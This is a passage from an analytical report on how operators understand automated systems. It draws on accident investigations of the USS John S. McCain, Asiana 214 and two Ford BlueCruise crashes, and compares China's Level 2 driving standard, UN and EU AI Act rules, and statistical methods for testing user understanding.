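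Interruptions have the same weakness. A developer may stop the agent because she spotted a mistake, changed her mind or thought it was taking too long. If she rarely interrupts, she may have correctly judged that the work is going well, or she may have stopped reading it. The drivers in the Tesla study answered reminders more quickly over time but watched the road less, so a log of their responses alone would have looked like progress.

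Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people to see how they use the tool and whether people without formal coding experience can direct it through complex work. With that many sessions, researchers can measure small changes in behaviour very precisely, but they still have to ask users what they believed about the agent, because session records contain what users typed and clicked. The company could do this in a small random sample of sessions by asking, before the agent starts work, "Which of these actions will it take without asking you?" The software has the correct answer, so it could mark the reply immediately and explain any mistake before the agent starts.

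## Accident investigations

Confusion about a system's state usually does no harm, but accident investigators study the cases that end badly. They use recorded data, wreckage and interviews to establish what the operator believed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has examined a naval collision, an airliner crash and two Level 2 car crashes in enough detail to compare the roles of training, displays and inattention.

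### Steering control on the USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait. The destroyer's bridge crew was moving engine control from the helmsman's station to another station, the lee helm. At 05:20:39, steering control moved to the lee helm too, according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner. The NTSB found that a crew member had transferred it unintentionally, according to findings reprinted in PassageMaker.

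The helmsman reported a loss of steering, but NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that the steering worked throughout and was controlled from a different station. While the crew tried to regain control, the port and starboard throttles no longer matched, so the propellers pushed unequally. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern then took over and briefly turned the rudder to port. The unequal thrust and the rudder movement swung the ship into the tanker's path, and the vessels collided at 05:24. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* reports that 10 sailors died and 48 were injured.

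The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* explains that transferring steering control normally required two people to act, but the ship was in backup manual mode, which removed this requirement. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, the new bridge system kept reporting steering problems, most of them false alarms, and the captain came to distrust it. He therefore often ordered backup manual mode, especially for delicate operations, because it had fewer automated functions. His distrust was reasonable, but backup manual mode made this mistake easier to make.

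The crew had little training on the system. Soule, drawing on the NTSB report, notes that the helmsman enlisted in February 2017 and qualified seven weeks before the collision. The lee helmsman and another member of the watch were on loan from the USS Antietam, which had a different bridge system. Sailors could qualify without demonstrating a transfer of control. gCaptain quotes one of the newest sailors aboard, who had no idea what many of the functions did. Professional Mariner reports that the crew also misunderstood what the emergency override button did.

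The NTSB found that the design of the touch screens made such errors more likely, and the Navy decided to replace them. More than three minutes passed between the transfer and the collision, but the information on the screens did not correct the helmsman's belief soon enough.

The NTSB named the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision* lists the NTSB's seven recommendations. One was to issue permanent guidance to keep such ships in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, and another was to make helmsmen show they could use all the system's functions at every station.

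The crew could have practised these transfers on the real ship, but the timing would have mattered. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists the decision to transfer engine control in a congested waterway among the failures. Making the same transfer in open water would have let a new helmsman learn, at little risk, that when the wheel doesn't respond, someone else may have control of the steering.

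### The autothrottle on Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco. The pilot flying was still gaining experience on the 777, and the pilot monitoring was his instructor, so this was training during use. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying had never, outside the simulator, flown a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope, the radio beam that guides the descent.

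NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, and AIN's *Asiana 214* together give the sequence:

1. The pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change and did not announce it. His instructor, who was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough for the next flap setting, probably missed the change. The target altitude was set to 3,000 feet, above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb.
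2. To stop the climb, he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. The automatic throttle responded by switching to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled the speed.
4. He then asked for the flight directors, which show the pilots what path to fly, to be off. If both had been off at the same moment, the automatic throttle would have started controlling the speed again, but they never were.

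The aircraft flew too low and slow. The crew abandoned the approach too late, and the aircraft hit the seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died and nearly 200 people were injured.

According to the broadcaster KQED, Asiana said both pilots reasonably believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft fast enough. The airline had an interest in this explanation because it was arguing that Boeing should have designed the throttle differently. But the NTSB found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described the system inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported that other pilots had found the throttle confusing too, although airlines had been flying 777s with it for 18 years.

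The mode display correctly changed to HOLD, but this was not very helpful because the word could easily suggest that something was holding the speed. The pilot had meant to stop a climb, but his action also switched off his speed protection. Sarter and Woods had described this kind of indirect mode change twenty years earlier.

However, the display also showed the airspeed, so the pilots could have seen that they were too slow without understanding HOLD. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) argues that they should have noticed their low speed whatever the throttle was doing. The pilots' association AOPA quotes the NTSB's acting chairman as saying that the pilots had "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand". The NTSB also thought that tiredness had probably made their performance worse.

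The NTSB asked Boeing to warn pilots about this sequence in the manual and to develop a low-speed alert that accounts for the phase of flight. It asked Asiana to reinforce the rule that pilots call out their inputs to the autopilot's control panel, and to revise how it qualifies instructors. A callout works rather like a probe, because saying the mode aloud gives the other pilot a chance to catch a mistake. But the other pilot has to know what the mode does, so an instructor with the same gap in knowledge as the trainee cannot correct the mistake.

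### Two Ford crashes in Level 2

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people in total. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 mode, hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

The driver in San Antonio, Texas, was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car's camera system classified him as attentive throughout these five seconds. It gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the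 timer.

There is no sign that the driver was confused about the mode. He correctly told police that BlueCruise was on. The instrument panel has different icons for hands-free driving and for the version of Level 2 that requires hands on the wheel. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required and alerted him. Both times it detected his hands on the wheel within two seconds, though he may have been responding only to the alerts.

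The NTSB blamed the crash on distraction and overreliance, and ruled out inexperience as a factor. The driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and he seemed to know the system when he spoke to Ford after the crash. But he declined an NTSB interview, and his mileage doesn't show how well he understood the system.

The driver may well have known that he had to watch the road without knowing the limits of the car's cruise control. Above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving, and he was travelling at about 75 mph. Ford chose this design so that the car would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times but did not mention this limit. Ford also told the investigators that it would not expect the automatic emergency braking to react to a stationary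 vehicle in such conditions. An instruction to keep watching is easier to neglect than a warning that the car will not brake for a stopped vehicle at this speed, but nobody can say whether the more specific warning would have kept this driver's eyes off the map.

The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. She was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera system recorded her as watching the road for the last five seconds before the crash, but its only image showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated this position in a similar car, the system classed a driver staring at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

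The driver in the Philadelphia crash told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode. She may have been using a casual name for Level 2, or she may have thought the car was in charge. The NTSB did not interview her and could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise. It nevertheless concludes later in the report that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash or in any of its earlier Level 2 investigations. For the Philadelphia crash, that conclusion goes further than the evidence, although alcohol, speed and the phone explain most of what happened.

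The NTSB considers learning about a system from a manual or dealer only the first step. Drivers then revise their mental models through use. A driver who has seen the car handle many straight, quiet roads comes to trust it there and stops watching, so nobody is ready to respond when the system eventually fails. This account agrees with the month-long observations of Level 2 drivers.

The NTSB made six new recommendations, none of them for driver training. It thinks that warnings and instructions do little to prevent inattention, and prefers designs that keep the driver involved. It asked Ford to make the camera system add up short glances away from the road and detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It also wanted Ford to keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding.

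### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the operator believed | What the system was doing | What the display or monitor did | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John S. McCain | The steering had failed | Steering normally, from another station | Touch screens made an accidental transfer easier | A few weeks on the system for some, with no need to demonstrate a transfer |
| Asiana 214 | The automatic throttle would maintain the speed | Leaving the speed to the pilots | Named the mode but not its consequence | Training that left out part of the throttle's behaviour |
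| San Antonio | Level 2 was on, which was correct | Steering and holding its speed, with no response to the stopped car | Counted very short glances as attention | More than 11,000 miles of use, and a manual that omitted a crucial limit |
| Philadelphia | The car was in "auto drive" | Steering and holding its speed, with no response to the stopped cars | Mistook a phone for the road | Unknown |

The case for training during use is strongest for the McCain. The crew lacked a specific piece of knowledge that they could have practised applying on the ship's own consoles, where they would have seen the result at once. The pilot of Asiana 214 would have been safer seeing HOLD demonstrated in a simulator than discovering it near the ground, and could then have reinforced the lesson by calling out modes on ordinary flights. Better displays might have prevented either accident even with the same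 crews. A message such as "steering is now at the lee helm" or "automatic throttle is not controlling speed" would have given each crew the fact it lacked.

The San Antonio driver comes closest to an operator who was well informed but inattentive. Another lesson about his duties would probably have added little. Feedback on his behaviour might have helped more, since he was in effect learning from the car that a fifth of a second was long enough to look at the road. The Philadelphia driver was intoxicated, and a lesson about BlueCruise would not have changed that.

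These judgements depend on beliefs that investigators reconstructed afterwards from incomplete records and from people with reasons to defend themselves. One of the San Antonio car's recorders saved nothing about the crash. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes a case in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He may have believed that the car was still controlling its speed, pressed the wrong pedal, or wanted to avoid blame. The car's data show that he pressed the accelerator, but not which of these explanations is right.

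Accident reports also have no comparison group, so the NTSB's finding that unfamiliarity played no part in its Level 2 cases doesn't show that new users are safe. New users do only a small share of the driving. If they accounted for 5% of Level 2 miles and crashed three times as often per mile as experienced users, they would still cause only about 14% of the crashes, and a set of six crashes would include none of theirs about 41% of the time.

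Investigators rarely study confusion that ends safely, so their reports cannot show how often people recover or what helps them. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* does describe some steering scares in which US Navy crews quickly regained control. It also cites a Navy study, "The Half-Life of Scared", according to which people tend to forget and return to bad habits about six months after a serious accident or fright. Comparing the training and consoles of the crews that recovered with those of the McCain would better show what prevents a collision than studying the McCain alone, though it would still miss unreported scares.

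## What rules and official test methods require

GB 47955-2026 is China's attempt to turn the aim of driver understanding into something an inspector can check. This mandatory national standard for Level 2 cars takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers user instructions and training as well as the car's functions, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). About 70% of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have Level 2 functions. 孙 (2026), in *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准发布*, reports that the reasons for the standard include unclear system limits and frequent crashes caused by misuse.

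Most of the detail below comes from 工业和信息化部's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), the industry ministry's consultation draft of September 2025. A revised draft followed in April 2026 (Internet Info Agency, *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released*, 2026), so the final wording may differ. 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范*, a reprint of a People's Daily article, and the headline of 陈's *智驾新国标明年落地* (2026) confirm the outline of the final standard.

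| Point | Draft of September 2025 | Press accounts of the final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The car blocks Level 2 until it recognises a trained driver | Users must read the instructions and take training before use |
| Recognition | By biometrics or account login, every time the car starts | No method given |
| Confirmation | At least every 30 days, drivers confirm that they have read and understood the instructions | Drivers confirm this periodically, with no interval given |
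| Ban | At least 30 minutes after repeated or prolonged inattention | Half an hour after three violations |
| Knowledge test | None in the chapter on user information | None mentioned |

### Training and a button press

If the commuter buys a car built to the draft, the car must check each time she starts it whether she has completed the training, for example by recognising her face or asking for her account password. She must also have confirmed that she has read and understood the instructions. She can confirm this only while the car is stationary, and doing so takes at least two separate actions, such as a long press or a double tap.

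Tying the training to a person is an improvement on a briefing from the dealer. If the commuter's neighbour borrows her car, Level 2 should stay off until he has had the training too. This works less well with accounts than with biometrics, because he can drive while she is logged in. For cars with several user accounts, the draft requires the instructions to explain such risks, and they could tell owners to log out before lending the car.

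The draft also requires the instructions to cover the driver's responsibilities, the system's abilities and limits, its operating domain, its states and how it moves between them, how to intervene, and what each signal means. A driver who learned all this would have a good mental model of the system. However, the chapter on user information doesn't specify how long the training must last, which of these topics it must include, or how well the driver must do. A manufacturer could apparently comply with either an excellent interactive lesson or a video that plays while the driver isn't paying attention.

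Requiring two actions prevents accidental confirmation, but it doesn't show that the driver has read the instructions. Suppose 60 of every 100 drivers understand the instructions, and all 100 press the button because they want to use Level 2. Then 60% of the drivers who confirm understand the instructions, the same share as among all drivers. A confirmation would be evidence of understanding only if drivers who didn't understand were less likely to press the button. It may still be useful as a record that the maker informed the driver, and a monthly prompt could help a driver who has forgotten a rarely seen limit, if she rereads the instructions.

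A short quiz would measure more. A driver who guesses on three questions with four possible answers each has a 1 in 64 chance of getting them all right. If she can keep trying, 20 random attempts raise her chance to about 27%, and in practice she would soon work out which answers the car accepts. The questions would therefore need to change, and even then the quiz would measure only lasting knowledge.

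The draft also doesn't tie the 30-day interval to software updates, though it refers to a separate national standard on them. A driver could confirm on Monday, receive an update on Tuesday that changes how the car behaves, and not have to confirm again for nearly a month.

### What the car must show

The draft has stricter requirements for displays. The car must give clear and sufficient information about the system's state, in forms that drivers can easily tell apart, and its design must not lead them to confuse Level 2 with other systems on board. Each time a Level 2 system is activated, a visual or audible signal must identify its type. The first activation after the car starts must also trigger a visual reminder that the driver still has to do their part of the driving.

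When a driver switches Level 2 off, one rule prohibits the car from automatically falling back to a simpler system, such as adaptive cruise control. This removes a common source of confusion, because the driver can assume that "off" means she controls both speed and steering.

If the driver's braking slows the car by no more than 30 km/h within two seconds, a Level 2 system may resume speed control by itself and accelerate to its earlier target. After harder braking, it must normally wait for a separate action from the driver. 全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), the drafting committee's explanatory notes, gives the example of slowing from 60 to 40 km/h, after which control may resume. The committee allows this because it thinks drivers may hesitate to brake if every touch of the pedal switches the system off.

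The reason is sensible, but the rule makes the car harder to predict. In all nine brands whose manuals Kim and colleagues checked for their survey, braking switched off speed and distance control. A driver who had correctly learned this could be surprised when a new car speeds up again after light braking. Makers may allow the car to do this but don't have to, so whether the driver or the system controls the speed after braking can depend on the car and on how hard she braked. The draft requires a continuous visual signal while the driver is intervening, which might help if it also shows what will happen when she lifts her foot.

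The car must also warn the driver when it detects that it is about to leave its operating domain. The maker must list for the assessors any limits the car cannot detect and explain why they do not make the system unsafe. In the drafting committee's example, a car that can't measure visibility in a dust storm might instead prevent activation when its sensors are partly blocked or detect only a short stretch of lane marking.

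Drivers probably need that list more than any other part of the file, because the car may give no warning when it reaches these limits. The draft requires the instructions to describe the system's limits and operating domain, but does not separately require them to identify the limits that the car cannot detect. The manual for the San Antonio driver's car omitted its limit with stationary vehicles. A manual written to the Chinese draft ought to mention such a limit, but it could still leave the driver expecting a warning.

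Inspectors check the displays by running track tests, reviewing documents and driving for at least 72 hours on each type of road the system can use. The drivers are test laboratory staff, who can establish that a message appears and that they can read it in daylight. Their opinion that the message is clear is weak evidence that a first-time owner would find it clear.

### Watching the driver's hands and eyes

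Above 10 km/h, the car must continuously check whether the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the areas that matter for driving. If the driver keeps looking away, the draft sets the following maximum times.

| Time since she looked away | What the car must have done | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Prompted her to look back | 167 metres |
| 8 seconds | Made the prompt stronger | 267 metres |
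| 13 seconds | Warned her to take control | 433 metres |
| 23 seconds | Started bringing itself to a stop | 767 metres |

If a driver takes their hands off the wheel but keeps watching the road, the car must give a first prompt within 10 seconds and a stronger one within another 10, then begin stopping within 10 more.

The car must then disable Level 2 for at least 30 minutes if any of the following happens because the driver has disengaged:

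- The car has to start bringing itself to a stop once.
- It warns her to take control twice after she has ignored the stronger prompts to look back.
- It gives three of the stronger prompts, for hands or eyes, within 30 minutes.

(A system that cannot stop the car by itself has an equivalent rule based on ten seconds of unanswered warnings.)

These rules measure the position of the driver's hands and eyes as a sign of attention. Inspectors can test them easily by letting go of the wheel or looking away and timing the car's response. But a driver can comply with them without understanding why she has to watch the road, just as the new Tesla drivers in the month-long study learned the timing of their reminders. In a car that uses the longest permitted times, she could look away for seven seconds, look back two seconds after the first prompt and just before the stronger one, and repeat this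 a minute later. None of those glances would count towards a ban, although the car would travel 233 metres during each one at 120 km/h. Limits on continuous glances away from the road would also not by themselves have caught the San Antonio driver, whose very short glances at the road reset the timer.

When the car disables Level 2, it must prompt the driver to read and understand the instructions. This is training during use, and it comes straight after the behaviour it is meant to correct. The prompt would help a driver who did not know she had to watch the road. But Boos and colleagues found that many drivers knowingly neglect this duty, and losing access to Level 2 is more likely to influence them than the prompt. The draft does not distinguish between these two kinds of driver, but a single question before Level 2 becomes available again, such as "Who was responsible for watching the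 road?", would help to do so.

The draft also requires makers to show that driver monitoring works for people with different features and clothing. That would help with drivers who wear sunglasses, but not with drivers who hold a phone up in their line of sight to the road, as in the Philadelphia crash.

### How the United Nations rules differ

Many countries outside China approve cars under United Nations regulations. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including some Level 2 functions, and the newer Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems more generally. The Chinese drafting committee compared both with its own text.

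| Subject | UN Regulation 79 | UN Regulation 171 | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt after hands leave the wheel | Within 15 seconds | Within 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | The same as Regulation 171 |
| Hands-free driving | No exemption listed | Allowed on motorways up to 130 km/h | Not allowed |
| First prompt after eyes leave the road | None | Within 5 seconds | Within 5 seconds |
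| Ban after inattention | None | Original version: for the rest of the ignition cycle after long disengagement. Amended version: 30 minutes | At least 30 minutes |
| Confirming the instructions | None | Only for lane changes that the system starts, usually every month | For every Level 2 system, at least every 30 days |

Under Regulation 171, the interval for confirmation can be three months if the car can distinguish between its users. If it recognises a driver who hasn't confirmed, it must request confirmation during that drive. The Chinese draft applies the confirmation requirement to more systems and keeps the interval at 30 days even when the car can identify the driver. It also adds the check on training, which does not appear in the committee's summary of either UN regulation.

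The difference in hands-free rules also affects mode awareness. In the BMW, the commuter may take her hands off the wheel in both Level 2 and Level 3, so she can't tell from her posture which mode is active. Under the Chinese rule, she would hold the wheel in Level 2 and could let go in Level 3. A press account in 太原新闻网 confirms that the final standard keeps the Level 2 requirement. This cue should help, although some drivers in the Gothenburg road study let go of the wheel in Level 2 despite the same rule.

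### Level 3 and above

A Level 3 driver may look away from the road, so her gaze is the wrong thing for a rule to measure. China's standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) article *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026) reports that Level 3 systems must monitor the driver's ability to take over and indicate when they are ready, active or switching off.

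Ability to take over is closer to what a Level 3 driver needs than gaze is, but it is different from understanding. A camera may be able to detect that she is awake and in her seat, but it can't show whether she knows that she may occasionally have to take over without a request.

Under the standard, user information covers the level of automation, the system's abilities and limits, its control strategy and how the user's role changes. Carmakers can provide it in the manual, on their website or on the car's screen. TechNode reports that the final text also covers user notices and human-machine interaction. According to the Beijing Youth Daily, inspectors examine the company's safety processes and its safety file for the product, and independent laboratories then confirm the results through simulation, track and road tests. The automation must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive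 driver, but the article describes no comparable benchmark for how well the user must understand it.

In June 2026, the UN adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to the Beijing Youth Daily, China's standard covers user notices and training in more detail than the global regulation. A manufacturer that meets the UN rules may therefore need to do more to comply in China.

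The UN rules are likely to change. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that China, the European Union, the United States and four other countries asked in November 2026 for authority to prepare amendments. They proposed at least two rounds, with the first drafts due by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. In September 2026, a UN working party also adopted a non-binding guidance document explaining the rules.

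### Oversight of AI outside driving

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, notice anomalies and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

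This is close to a legal description of a sound mental model and calibrated trust. But Article 14 mainly governs how the system is designed. A company can satisfy an assessor with documents showing that the system enables a person to understand it, without any evidence that a particular overseer does. Article 26 comes closer to requiring that evidence, but it sets no test or pass mark for competence. Neither article applies directly to ordinary car approval, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle laws.

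Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required organisations that provide or use AI to take measures, as far as they could, to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, taking account of each person's knowledge and the context of use. Under the European Commission's guidance, organisations did not have to measure employees' knowledge or obtain certificates, although they could keep training records. An organisation could therefore use course attendance as its evidence, without testing staff before or after the course.

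The Act originally applied its main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems in uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed replacing companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy. The dates and duties now in force may therefore differ from the original ones, and the current consolidated text of the Act lists them.

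U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing of the weapon, and training that teaches operators and commanders what the autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions.

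This requirement is easier to test than a general demand for clarity because testers know that a trained operator must be able to understand the display. But the directive leaves others to decide which questions an operator must answer and how many mistakes are acceptable. To help with this, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has published a framework on human-systems integration, which advises test planners to evaluate how operators work with an AI system as well as how accurate the model is. The framework is guidance, so it can lead a programme to measure understanding, but it doesn't set a pass mark for all programmes.

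### Why regulators check what they check

Very few of these requirements measure understanding itself.

| Requirement | What an inspector can verify | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training before Level 2 starts (China's 2025 draft) | The car recognises someone recorded as trained | Exposure to a lesson |
| Monthly confirmation (China's 2025 draft) | The driver completes two actions while parked | A button press |
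| Prompts and bans (China's 2025 draft and UN Regulation 171) | The car responds on time when hands or eyes leave their place | Attention, through posture and gaze |
| Information about the system's state (China's 2025 draft) | The right signals appear and test staff can tell them apart | The quality of the display |
| Monitoring of the Level 3 driver (GB 44721-2026) | The car detects whether she is able to take over | Readiness to act |
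| Human oversight (EU AI Act) | Documents on the design, and the competence of the people assigned | Mostly the opportunity to understand |
| AI literacy (EU AI Act, original Article 4) | Records of training or other measures | Usually exposure to a lesson |
| Operator training and interfaces (Directive 3000.09) | Training programmes and results from realistic tests | Understanding, if the programme chooses to test it |

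The Chinese drafting committee first went through UN Regulation 171 clause by clause to separate the requirements it could measure from those that inspectors would have to assess through the maker's design documents. Four laboratories then helped it try out its track tests on six car models, and it adjusted some of the test conditions. Timing a prompt after a driver lets go of the wheel suits this process well, because every laboratory can do it in the same way. Under the draft, inspectors check the whole chapter on user information through documents alone, although they also check on the road that the car blocks untrained drivers.

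The committee chose training, instructions, monitoring and bans to reduce misuse and because Level 2 needs a driver who keeps taking part in the driving. It does not explain why it left out a knowledge test. One likely reason is that authorities approve a type of car before anyone owns one, so they can't test its future drivers, though they can require a function that will stop untrained ones. They would also have to choose questions that suit every brand, set a pass mark and decide what happens to owners who keep failing.

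Those difficulties apply to testing every driver. Regulators could instead test a sample of ordinary people to see whether a maker's training and display work. The US Food and Drug Administration already recommends something similar for medical devices. Its 2016 guidance advises makers to test the final design with at least 15 representative users from each distinct group, and to question them about essential knowledge that makers cannot assess by watching them use the device.

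For a car, the maker could recruit people who had never used the system, give them only the training that buyers would get, and ask them during a simulated drive who had to watch the road. Fifteen people would be too few to rule out a serious misunderstanding, because if 10% of buyers had it, there would still be about a 21% chance (0.9^15) that none of the 15 would show it. With 29 people, that chance falls just below 5%. A regulator could therefore require that none of 29 participants make a dangerous error, as evidence that fewer than 10% of buyers would make it. Whether 10% is strict enough depends on the user and the conditions.

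Such a test would cost more than inspecting documents. Makers might also coach participants or design lessons around the known questions. An independent laboratory could reduce both risks by recruiting the participants itself and drawing questions from a larger, unpublished set. It would also need to repeat the test when an update changed the modes or the messages. The draft already provides for extra testing when certain features of an approved system change, including the messages drivers see as it switches on and off, so the laboratory could repeat the user test then.

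## How the criteria should change with the user and the operating context

Whether it is acceptable for 10% of users to share a misunderstanding depends on what the misunderstanding can cause. In a program that drafts letters, it might waste a little of their time. In a car model with 100,000 owners, it could lead 10,000 people to look away from the road when they should be watching it. It therefore makes sense to set the criterion by first deciding how much harm people will tolerate, then working out how often a user may be wrong.

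### Working back from the harm

Suppose a driver goes through *N* mode changes a year and misreads a proportion *m* of them. She usually notices in time, but in a proportion *u* of these misreadings she doesn't recover before they do harm. Then:

Harmful confusions a year = *N* × *m* × *u*

If people will tolerate at most *T* harmful confusions a year, the highest acceptable misreading rate is *m* = *T* / (*N* × *u*).

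The commuter makes 500 trips a year. Suppose the mode changes once on each trip and the tolerance is 0.01 harmful confusions a year, or one a century. If 1% of misreadings go unrecovered, she can misread at most 0.2% of the changes, or one a year. If 10% go unrecovered, the limit falls to 0.02%, or one every ten years.

| Situation | Mode changes a year | Misreadings not recovered | Harmful confusions tolerated a year | Misreadings allowed | Error-free probes needed for 95% confidence |
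|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time to recover | 500 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Little time to recover | 500 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |
| Four changes on every trip | 2,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| More severe harm | 500 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.02% | About 15,000 |
| A software agent whose mistakes cost little | 500 | 1% | 1 | 20% | 14 |

These inputs are invented, and real ones affect each other. A driver with four changes per trip has more chances to make a mistake but also gets more practice at reading the display. The formula should count only dangerous misreadings, such as thinking the car is monitoring the road when it isn't, so the probes should come when that mistake is possible.

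The user's characteristics affect the same inputs. Age and tiredness mostly change how often the user recovers in time, while experience changes how often she misreads the mode. Her role can change the tolerance, because an airline pilot's mistake endangers far more people than a commuter's.

### More probes than one person can answer

A driver who misreads a proportion *m* of changes will answer *n* probes without an error with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that her error rate is below *m*, this probability must be at most 5%, which takes about 3/*m* probes. At one probe per trip, the commuter would need three years to answer 1,500 probes and thirty years to answer 15,000, and her car's software would change many times before she finished.

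A single error would raise the number of probes required from 1,500 to about 2,400. Even a driver with a misreading rate of 0.02%, a tenth of what the criterion allows, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 1,500 probes.

No individual test can certify a driver to this level. A perfect score on ten probes shows, with 95% confidence, only that she misreads fewer than about 26% of changes. Such a test can still catch serious misunderstandings, since a driver who misreads half the changes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a perfect score.

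To test for lower rates, a maker would have to pool answers from many drivers. One answer from each of 1,500 randomly chosen drivers would be enough for the 0.2% criterion if nobody made an error. Ten answers from each of 150 drivers would be weaker evidence, because a driver who misunderstands a symbol tends to get it wrong repeatedly.

Pooling also hides differences between drivers. Suppose 1% of drivers misread a fifth of all mode changes and the rest never misread any. The average is 0.2%, which meets the criterion. But if drivers fail to recover from 1% of their misreadings, each driver in the error-prone group would have about one harmful confusion a year, a hundred times the tolerance. A ten-probe test would catch about 89% of these drivers, so makers need both pooled evidence and a short individual test.

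The pooled answers must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system. The National Academies advise developers to consider the context of use, including the users, their tasks and the range of situations they may face. They cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Similarly, 1,500 correct answers on dry motorways in daylight would be little evidence of how well tired drivers would answer in snow.

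The alternative is a system that tolerates more mistakes. If earlier warnings and automatic braking cut the share of misreadings that go unrecovered from 10% to 1%, drivers could misread ten times as many changes at the same risk. For the strictest criteria, this is more realistic than making people ten times more accurate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of misreadings go unrecovered, the maker would still need about 300 misreadings that all ended safely, and would probably have to stage most of them in a simulator.

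### Age, tiredness and time to recover

Older drivers may understand a situation as well as younger ones but need more time. Martinez and Huang (2024), in *From young to old*, tested 11 people aged 18 to 29 and 10 people aged 65 to 76 in a simulated Level 3 car. Participants watched a TED talk until a take-over request warned them of an obstacle seven seconds ahead. They pressed the brake when they had taken in the situation, and the screen then went dark for three SAGAT questions, including one about what the car would do next. The older group averaged 2.1 correct answers and the younger group 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. But the older group took 4.67 seconds to press the brake, and the younger group took 3.85.

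A difference of 0.8 seconds can matter when time is short. If drivers' average times are normally distributed with the spread the study's figures imply, about 30% of the older drivers and 4% of the younger ones would typically need more than five seconds, and almost nobody in either group would need more than seven. Two more seconds of warning would therefore help the older drivers more than a stricter test of their knowledge. These percentages are rough because the groups were tiny and participants only had to press the brake, not steer.

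Other studies agree that time matters but disagree about how much slower older drivers are:

- *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024) compared 42 older drivers, with an average age of 65.5, with 40 younger ones in partially automated driving. The older drivers took over later and less smoothly, even though they were less drowsy and paid less attention to other activities.
- *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* tested 76 drivers and found that 20 seconds was enough time to take over, although older drivers responded and made decisions more slowly.
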